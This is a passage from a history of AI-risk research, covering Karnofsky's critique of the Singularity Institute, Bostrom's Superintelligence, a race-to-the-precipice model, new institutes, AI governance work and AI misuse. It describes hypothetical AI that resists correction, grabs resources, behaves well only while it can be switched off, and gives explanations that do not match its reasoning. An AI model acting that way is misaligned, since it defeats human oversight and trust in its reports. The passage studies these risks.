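In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. He first criticised the institute's plan to work out a theory of Friendliness before anyone built a superhuman AI. Even if the plan succeeded and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof that the AI was safe, he wrote, he would put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once somebody switched it on.

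The proof might contain a mistake, or its formal definition of safety might not match what its authors meant. The definition they intended might itself be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that became apparent only after the AI had begun to change the world. Cryptographers had made errors of this kind even after decades of practice with security proofs. The institute itself said that a small error would be fatal, and its plan did not allow for testing the theory by experiment.

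Karnofsky's alternative was the tool he had described to Tallinn. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries out the action. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool, or easily could, and that the institute had assumed advanced AI would be an agent with one overriding goal. He also thought a powerful tool could help people study how to make an agent safe. He argued that the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by concentrating on agents.

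He also thought that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. It seemed to need a sudden jump from ordinary software to superhuman intelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they would change both the world and the problem before anyone needed a theory of Friendliness. Programmers might also find that they couldn't separate intelligence from good behaviour in practice. For example, the makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge how clever it was only by how much it helped people. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

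He acknowledged that these objections were not a tight case, and said that the institute's arguments were too vague to allow one. His two figures of 90% were also intuitions, and he gave no calculation for either.

### The institute as an organisation

Karnofsky judged the institute on public information, and largely on whether it had ever exposed itself to a test it could fail. The institute wanted to warn the world about AI, but he had read most of its output without finding a clear answer to his main objections. He counted that against its competence as well as its theory. The institute also had few impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either man agreed with its specific views.

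The institute had few measurable goals beyond things like a new website and more papers. Karnofsky suggested that it could test itself by inventing something useful and harmless, preferably a product people would buy. In his conversation with Tallinn, he had mentioned speech recognition and translation. Tallinn had compared this test to insisting that the cure for a fatal disease must also have some other use. The test was demanding for a research charity, and the Future of Humanity Institute would also have failed it.

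Karnofsky made a stronger case about rationality. Many of the institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, and the institute was setting up a separate group to teach the skill. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them. But he thought people could write well about reasoning without being good at it, just as they could about basketball, and he saw no achievements that would justify the belief. He thought the belief could do harm, because people who consider their critics less rational have little reason to improve their arguments and tend to hire people who already agree with them.

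Karnofsky also saw a mismatch between the institute's goals and how its staff spent their time. It aimed to develop Friendly AI, or a theory that others could use, but its core staff seemed mostly occupied with blog posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books. The 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, also bothered Karnofsky. He thought a loss of this size in such a small organisation showed a major failure in hiring, financial controls or both.

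He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's own mission better than donating. He told donors not to support an organisation just because it was the only one working on their cause, and suggested they save the money in a fund for future work on existential risk. He also praised the staff's sincerity and said the institute's new leaders seemed an improvement.

### Replies

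Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as a researcher in September 2011 and became its executive director two months later. He read a draft of the critique and said its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but ones the institute had never clearly answered. In a comment preserved on Karnofsky's page, he listed what had changed since he arrived. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and a list of open research problems. Three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts, and courts had ordered repayment of much of the stolen money. Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

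Yudkowsky commented that the institute could not have made these improvements with the money it had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed publicly, writing that most of the changes had cost little and that many came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was very close to Karnofsky's complaint. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run an organisation, and that the money had kept the institute going until it found somebody who could.

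Another commenter, who had watched several volunteer-run charities become professional, thought the institute's slow development was normal. But a reader of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* suggested that if the institute had ignored well-known basics of management, it might also be ignoring basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

The institute conceded much less on the theory. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that calling an AI a "tool" did not specify a design. He argued that anyone building a tool that explains its plans must specify what counts as a good explanation. If the program scores explanations by how pleased the user is, it will favour pleasing ones over true ones. If a plan involves a new protein, the user may be unable to check it. Building a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also disputed that most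 software waits for permission, citing cars that adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs that buy and sell shares in microseconds.

Muehlhauser added in July that even if the first six teams built only tools, the incentives to build agents would remain, and the seventh team might build one. He also denied that the institute's case depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted, so somebody should already be studying the problem.

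Karnofsky answered that a broader mission made the institute harder to support. Donors can check whether an organisation with a narrow task delivers the results it promised, but they have to trust the judgment of one that aims to reduce the risks of AI in general, by whatever means seem best. He thought such an organisation would need to be exceptionally impressive to deserve that trust.

### Reform and a new name

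The critique probably had less influence on the reforms than the order of publication might suggest. Muehlhauser's list covered September 2011 to May 2012, so everything on it was done or under way before the critique appeared. Karnofsky's questions in early 2011 may have encouraged the changes, but the institute had already begun to improve its accounts and board in 2010, after the theft.

The separate group became the Center for Applied Rationality and took over the training. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It now concentrated on mathematics that might bear on the safety of advanced AI. Karnofsky kept asking who was doing what. Notes of an October 2013 conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2013) mention research workshops, a set of open problems that Yudkowsky needed to write up, and work that the mathematician Paul Christiano had begun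 at a workshop in November 2012. Christiano was studying how a formal system could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about itself.

This work was much closer to the institute's stated goal than blogging or diet advice, and outside mathematicians could check it. It did not resolve Karnofsky's doubts about whether a theory worked out in advance would make any real AI safer.

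### Tools and agents in 2026

The chatbots that brought AI to the general public from late 2022 were mostly tools in Karnofsky's sense. They answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. As of 2026, companies also sell agents that write and run code, search the web and operate other software, often with a person checking only some of the steps. In a typical agent, a language model proposes an action, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. This design is very close to Tallinn's "master" program.

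The tool–agent objection failed as a forecast of what people would build. Karnofsky had said that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but connecting a language model to a computer proved easy, and it was tempting because an assistant that needs approval for every step saves less work. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 had understood this from his own job. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural.

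In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky also assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could program it. He noted that superhuman chess programs had come from humans writing good algorithms, not from machines that started with only the rules and taught themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from only the rules and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Developers likewise train language models on enormous amounts of text without first working out how intelligence works. Amodei's guess that a large company might change the outlook entirely was more accurate. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

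Other parts of the objection have held up better. The same model can do less damage if it can only give advice, so having it display plans without executing them remains a useful safety control. Karnofsky proposed removing human review one step and one domain at a time, after each step had proved reliable, which is still sensible advice for anyone using an agent. He was also right that the institute had assumed, with little argument, that advanced AI would pursue one overriding goal. Developers do not write such a goal into a language model.

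Language models weaken his case for tools, however. He expected a tool to show its options and scores, so that users would have no reason to fear deception. But a language model contains billions of learned numbers, and the explanation it gives may not match the process that produced its answer. Developers also train these models partly on human ratings, which can reward an answer for being agreeable instead of accurate, a problem much like one Yudkowsky had warned about.

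Karnofsky's demand for experiments has held up best. Researchers can now test safety methods on working models and find out when a method fails, which nobody could do in 2012. It is still uncertain whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

In a conversation published by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, and he resisted drawing a sharp line between these and existential risks. By September 2016 he counted AI risk among three key issues on which he had changed his mind. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters was about Pascal's mugging. He recalled that many of them had accepted much of his criticism but still argued that an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best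 charity.

Karnofsky had never dismissed the danger of advanced AI. In 2010 he was already calling the risks enormous, and his 2012 critique described reducing existential risk as a promising cause. He later gave AI much more weight within that cause. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell under his leadership, became a major funder of work on AI risk and published its own review of MIRI in 2016.

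## 2011–2016: new institutes and the book Superintelligence

While Karnofsky was questioning the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute was shifting towards AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that the problem of superintelligent machines turned out to be much deeper than expected, and the chapter grew into a book of its own. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*, and became a bestseller. By then AI was one of the institute's main subjects, and several new organisations were working on it too.

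### How AI became the Oxford institute's main subject

In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, although the programme preserved by the Future of Humanity Institute shows that it also covered other subjects. Friday was about the unity of consciousness, and Saturday covered group, animal, emotional and artificial intelligence. On Sunday Bostrom spoke about controlling a superintelligence and Yudkowsky explained why Friendly AI is "not that simple". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, described how neuroscience and machine learning might together produce AGI. The organisers also informally polled the audience about machine intelligence (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*).

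Three and a half years before *Superintelligence* was published, a workshop met at the Ashmolean Museum to discuss Bostrom's manuscript. Participants had to read about 125 pages beforehand. His argument therefore faced outside critics unusually early for a book.

The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. In December 2012 it held a two-day conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, jointly with the annual meeting of researchers trying to build such systems, so that the two groups could hear each other. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* introduces the conference. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, which Sandberg gives as one reason the institute's researchers began to publish at ordinary AI conferences.

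The Future of Humanity Institute's technical reports give a rough measure of the change. The three from 2008 were about catastrophic risks and brain emulation. Five of the 11 reports from 2010 to 2016 listed in the institute's *Archived Papers* were about AI. The series mostly contains papers that did not suit a journal, so it is only a small sample of the institute's work.

### The argument of Superintelligence

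Bostrom begins with a fable, which Ough retells, about sparrows who decide to find an owl egg and raise the owl to help build their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others ignore him. The book argues for Scronkfinkle's position.

The book's argument starts with the ways something far more intelligent than people might come to exist. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review in the journal *Futures*, lists these as AI, brain emulation, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible route. A digital mind has large advantages over a brain because its owner can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processors. He also thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein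 and a superintelligence, so a machine could pass through the whole range of human intelligence soon after entering it.

Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort going into making a system more intelligent, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At some point, which he called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty rises as fast as the effort. Bostrom did not rule out a transition lasting decades, but thought one lasting between minutes and a few years was more likely.

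The speed matters because it affects how far the leading project gets ahead of its rivals. Katja Grace summarises this step in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a weekly online guide to the book. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources is enough for complete world domination. It could use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body able to solve every major problem of global coordination. Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead would matter little in a transition lasting decades but could be decisive in one lasting weeks.

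If one system might end up with that much power, a great deal depends on its goals. Bostrom made two claims about them:

- **The orthogonality thesis.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, care only about counting blades of grass.
- **The instrumental convergence thesis.** Agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same things along the way, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

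Together they imply that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous unless somebody had chosen its goals very carefully. A machine with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction and to take resources that people need. It would also have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety.

Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem. He divided the possible solutions into limits on what the machine can do and ways of choosing its goals. A machine much cleverer than the people who set the limits may get around them, and a goal that seems sensible can have terrible consequences. Brundage quotes Armstrong's example of a machine that has to keep people "safe and happy" and does so by entombing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom found that machines that only answer questions,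 and the "tool AI" that Karnofsky had recommended, could also be dangerous.

Finally, Bostrom recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce risk, a principle he called differential technological development. On this principle, a method of control should clearly come before superintelligence. He also saw a case for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. In 2000 Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but he saw no need then to wait for a method of control.

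Brundage thought the book by far the best work on the subject to date, but found this last part thin. Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or how, and reached no firm conclusion even about brain emulation. He wanted AI projects to collaborate, but didn't explain how competing companies could be brought to do so. The schedule in *Superintelligence reading group*, which Grace ran for MIRI, has a similar imbalance, with ten of its 29 weeks on controlling a machine or choosing its values and four on technology strategy and collaboration. Brundage had some ties to this small field, and thanked Grace and Seth Baum, who each led a new organisation in it, for comments.

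### Could one project outrun the world?

After reading the book, Robin Hanson repeated his 2008 objection that no single project could improve faster than everybody else combined. Paul Christiano made a similar objection in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies normally spread because an invention is worth more when more people use it, so a small group usually does better by selling or leasing it. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world on its own. Even then, he added in the comments, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. On his figures, that would be $10 trillion, or about an eighth of the world economy in 2014.

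The book answers that a lead in time can turn into a much larger lead in ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that one project is 30 days ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If their systems double in ability every year, the leader is about 6% better. If they double every three days, the leader is about 1,000 times better. A commenter on Grace's guide added that a project wouldn't need half of the world economy to dominate, since control of a few important things, such as the main armies, might be enough.

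Christiano accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could give one group a decisive advantage. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and argued that anyone who predicts one has to explain why AI would differ from earlier technologies. The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast the transition would be and whether the leader could keep its methods secret. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* offers the analogy of a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. The company takes over the world unless the potion leaks or somebody sells it to a rival. Christiano calculated that a tenfold improvement would leave a billion-dollar company far short of taking over the world.

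Bostrom had shown that a sudden transition would be extremely dangerous and that nobody could rule it out, but not that it was likely. His case for starting research early does not depend on a sudden transition being likely, since working out how to control advanced AI could take decades and many systems with badly chosen goals might also do great harm.

### Racing to the precipice

If the first superintelligence could decide the future, every team building one has a reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to work out how much safety such teams would give up. The Oxford institute published the paper, but MIRI notes that Carl Shulman contributed while he was a MIRI research fellow, so either organisation could include it in its record.

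The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to µ, which represents the importance of skill. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which makes little difference if µ is 50 and a great deal if µ is 2.

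The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.
- **The cost.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

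Teams lower their safety until lowering it further brings no net benefit, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, they take every precaution.

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take larger risks to make up for their lower capability.

When every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so a leader with a small margin has to take large risks to stay ahead.

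For example, suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2. If neither knows either team's capability, each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the paper's formula gives a risk of 33%, and if both capabilities are public it gives 42%. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
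|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors, more enmity and a smaller role for skill all raise the risk here, as expected. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can tell that cutting precautions could decide the race. The 0% risk in the first row depends on there being only two teams, and a third would raise it to 33%.

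However, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They were more cautious about recommending secrecy, which reduces the risk in much of the model but can prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

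Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The paper lists several other simplifications. Real teams have uncertain information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others and cannot be sure how safe their own systems are. Some might prefer a disaster to a particular rival's victory, which would mean an enmity above 1. The model also has no government that could impose rules and no way for teams to share safety research.

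The 2013 model's largest omission may be time, since each team chooses its level of safety once and then the race ends. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into many rounds, in which reckless developers move faster but may suffer a setback of their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment and can stop altogether. When the danger is moderate, both racing and holding back can be stable, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy can do harm in this setting, because hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back, according to a finding by Fudenberg and Koh cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The 2013 result that ignorance is safer therefore applies to a race in which nobody can agree to slow down.

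### Six new organisations

Six organisations that worked on these questions started between 2011 and 2016. Their work overlapped a good deal, but each had a question or method that distinguished it from the Oxford institute and MIRI.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. It studies how threats to civilisation compare and interact, and which actions would reduce the total risk most. Its researchers use the methods of professional risk analysis, such as the fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break down an accident into the events that must happen first. Baum and Barrett later drew one for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. A fault tree can't supply reliable probabilities for events that have never happened, but critics can use it to identify which step they disagree with.

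The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky the year before. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, helped set it up and became its first executive director. The centre studies extreme risks from AI, biology and environmental damage, and brings scientists from different departments together with policymakers. In an article for general readers, quoted in Reason's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords*, Price and Tallinn warned against the comforting idea that a superior intelligence would be like us, "just a lot cleverer".

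The Foundational Research Institute was founded in 2013 and became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. It studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, which could happen even if humanity survives. It works on AI partly because powerful systems might fight or threaten one another, and its researchers use philosophy and game theory to study how to avoid that.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others, mainly brought people together and gave out money. It organised conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, where AI researchers met people who worried about their work. Sandberg calls both influential. The institute has a weaker record of its own research on strategic questions than the other five, but it is fairer to judge it on field-building, which was its contribution in these years.

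AI Impacts, which Grace and Christiano started in 2014, studies when advanced AI will arrive and how suddenly. Its researchers collect evidence, often from the history of other technologies, and publish it on a website in short pages that they can correct. One later page is *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away and thought that progress would rarely come in large lumps. He pointed out that no academic field looks lumpy if one measures progress by the citations each paper receives. This is relevant to his disagreement with Bostrom, though citations are a poor measure of how much a discovery changes what machines can do. AI Impacts was tiny. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in December 2016 and later renewed it.

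The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Cambridge led it, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The centre studies AI's effects, from present-day uses to machines smarter than people, and involves historians, lawyers and literary scholars as well as philosophers and computer scientists. A university can defend such a broad subject more easily than a narrow one, but much of the centre's work has little to do with advanced AI.

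The groups behind the six new names were connected through their people, so their opinions were not fully independent. Tallinn helped to found two of the organisations, Price helped to found one Cambridge centre and directed the other, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. If several of these groups agreed about a risk, an outsider could not treat their agreement as separate confirmation.

### More money

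The Oxford institute's own accounts show that its funding grew. According to Sandberg, the Martin School gave it £1.3 million over the seven years from 2006 to 2012, or less than £190,000 a year. A second grant from the school provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study the long-term effects of future technology. The institute still needed other funders, and from 2013 to 2016 it received £0.9 million from Amlin, a reinsurance company, to study whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit".

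In 2015 Elon Musk, who had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The Future of Life Institute distributed the money through an open competition, and researchers at the Oxford institute won $1.8 million in the first round. That was about £1.2 million at the time, nearly as much as the Martin School's first seven years of support. The European Research Council added a €2 million grant that was not specifically for AI. It funded a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty, which aimed to find something better than the precautionary principle.

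Sandberg dates the large increase in funding to the period after the book's success. The book very probably helped, but AI was also advancing quickly in these years, and donors might have become interested anyway. A new centre led by Bostrom, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, received $1.5 million of the 2015 money and opened in 2016 to work on AI policy.

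## 2016–2022: research groups on AI governance

In the 2013 race model, teams could choose complete safety but gave some of it up to win, so solving the alignment problem would not have helped them. Sandberg recalls that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute similarly came to think that getting people to develop and use AI safely would be a separate set of problems, even with a technical solution.

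An alignment method protects nobody unless the leading developers use it, and using it will probably take them time and money. An aligned system does what its owner wants, and the owner may be a dictator or a government preparing for war. This is why three of Dafoe's four catastrophic risks do not require a misaligned system.

Dafoe described all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that takes a 1% risk of a global catastrophe bears only a tiny part of the expected loss, so it has too little self-interested reason to be careful. A national government also has too little reason to be careful, because many of the victims would live in other countries or would not have been born yet.

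He concluded that the right institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. "Sufficient" is a strong claim, because institutions can't make an AI safe if nobody knows how. They would have to restrain every developer until somebody found out, perhaps for decades. But the argument shows that the problem needs people who understand states, markets and laws. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk by Dafoe at CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, calls for "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

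### From Yale to Oxford to independence

Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale, where he started a research group on the global politics of AI in 2016. In 2017 he gave a talk in Boston calling for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He also joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that year to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018.

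GovAI was small at first. In its 2018 annual report, it counted five full-time researchers and more than ten publications and manuscripts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said "almost a dozen" people were working on the problem, which probably included affiliates. GovAI eventually became the Oxford institute's largest team.

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre could keep its university status only if he did. The group therefore became an independent nonprofit, although Sandberg attributes the move to the university's restrictions. It relaunched in October 2021 under Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group.

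A reader of the announcement asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, since regulation might affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI replied that it hadn't yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but that people would probably withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear interest. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become the group's president, with an advisory role, and Garfinkel was running it. GovAI also published a policy on conflicts of interest.

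After becoming independent, the group still relied heavily on a single institution, Open Philanthropy, which had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the wiki article *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, so Open Philanthropy had provided about four-fifths of the total from these three funders.

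### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe drafted his agenda in July 2017 and released the first full version in August 2018. He compared the subject to planning a new city. The planners need to know the price and strength of steel, what developers, residents and businesses want, and how these groups might harm one another. They also need some idea of what a good city would look like.

Dafoe used "technical landscape" for questions about what AI could do, when and in what order its abilities might arrive, and how much it would take to make AI safe. "AI politics" is about the people and organisations involved, including whether better surveillance would make dictatorships last longer and what could start or end a race between countries. "Ideal governance" asks what institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and which values those institutions should serve.

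The parts depend on one another. For example, rival countries might agree to build only safe systems, but the agreement would be hard to enforce unless inspectors had a technical way to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

Dafoe first asked whether progress would be rapid and broad. If AI gained most important abilities at almost the same time, there would be little point in studying which came first. He showed how this might happen with a simple model in which progress needs three inputs, X, Y and Z, and the scarcest one sets the limit, so that progress equals min(X, Y, Z). If Y and Z are already at 1 but X is at 0, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 takes progress straight to 1. X might be an idea, with enough computers and data already available to exploit it. This kind of jump doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself, so it gave people who doubted Yudkowsky's feedback loop another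 reason to take sudden progress seriously.

The agenda has 19 pages on the technical landscape, 14 on politics and only four on ideal governance. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe added a fourth part, "policy", for turning long-term goals into practical near-term steps. He chose not to rank the questions for the field as a whole. Instead, he told researchers to favour important, tractable and neglected questions that suited their skills, or to start with whichever ones interested them most. This is reasonable advice for a new researcher, but it gives a funder little help.

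GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define the field, and Sandberg makes a similar claim, though both are judging work from their own organisations. GovAI's research has since narrowed to concentrate on threats to security from general-purpose AI and how companies, regulators and international bodies should respond. It also studies who should have access to the large amounts of computing power that advanced AI requires.

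### Malicious uses of AI

In February 2017 the Oxford institute held a workshop on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the findings along with further research. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, and they left out mass unemployment and races between developers.

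"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) mainly argued that AI could make attacks cheaper. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the criminal researches one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better but takes skilled labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that each tailored message costs $50 and one in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs $1,000, so only fairly rich victims are worth targeting. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 10 cents, each success costs $2 and almost everybody becomes a worthwhile target.

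Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice or directing swarms of drones that no human team could steer. They expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems too, for example by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In one of their fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb works among a ministry's robots until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches and kills her.

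Brundage and colleagues relied on existing demonstrations, expert judgment and reasoning from general features of AI, such as how easily people can copy it. They warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and said that they still disagreed among themselves on many points. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research on such attacks, notes that Brundage and colleagues did not name specific methods for carrying them out. Leaving out the methods makes the predictions harder to check, though publishing them might have helped criminals.

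The prediction about phishing was right, though slightly early. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), studies from 2023 and mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than phishing written by people, but newer studies found that fully automated phishing could match human experts. Criminals can also rent FraudGPT, a malicious AI system, for $200 a month, which fits the prediction that more people would be able to carry out attacks. The physical scenarios have been less accurate, since terrorists have not commonly used autonomous robots as weapons.

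Brundage and colleagues also asked whether companies could limit misuse through "central access", which means letting customers use an AI system without giving them its technical details. Many leading developers now sell their models this way, though they also have a commercial reason to do so.

### China's AI strategy

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Western commentators took this as evidence that China was about to overtake the United States, or already had. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher in Dafoe's group, tested this idea in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), using Chinese-language sources and comparing the plan with earlier Chinese technology policies. He found that local governments, companies and researchers had their own goals, so it was a mistake to treat the country's AI effort as one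 project run from Beijing.

Ding also built an index of each country's potential in AI. It combined measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, such as investment in AI companies. China scored 17 to the United States' 33 and was ahead only in data.

The index was useful because it made Ding's assumptions visible, but some of its measures were crude. For example, he used the number of mobile phone users to represent access to data. That made sense when companies trained systems on their customers' behaviour, but developers of language models rely heavily on text from the public internet, so a large population of phone users helps them much less.

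Ding's description of China in 2018 as a strong competitor that was still behind has held up well. The gap later narrowed, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released models close to the best American ones. The weakness he found in hardware remained, and American restrictions on chip exports made it more serious.

### The windfall clause

If one company built AI that could do most human work, it might earn a large share of the world's income. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies promise in advance to give away part of any such profits. This promise should be easier to make while enormous profits are still unlikely.

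The payment would work like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The bands would depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, and assumed that gross world product would be $268 trillion that year.

| Band, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the band | Payment |
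|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
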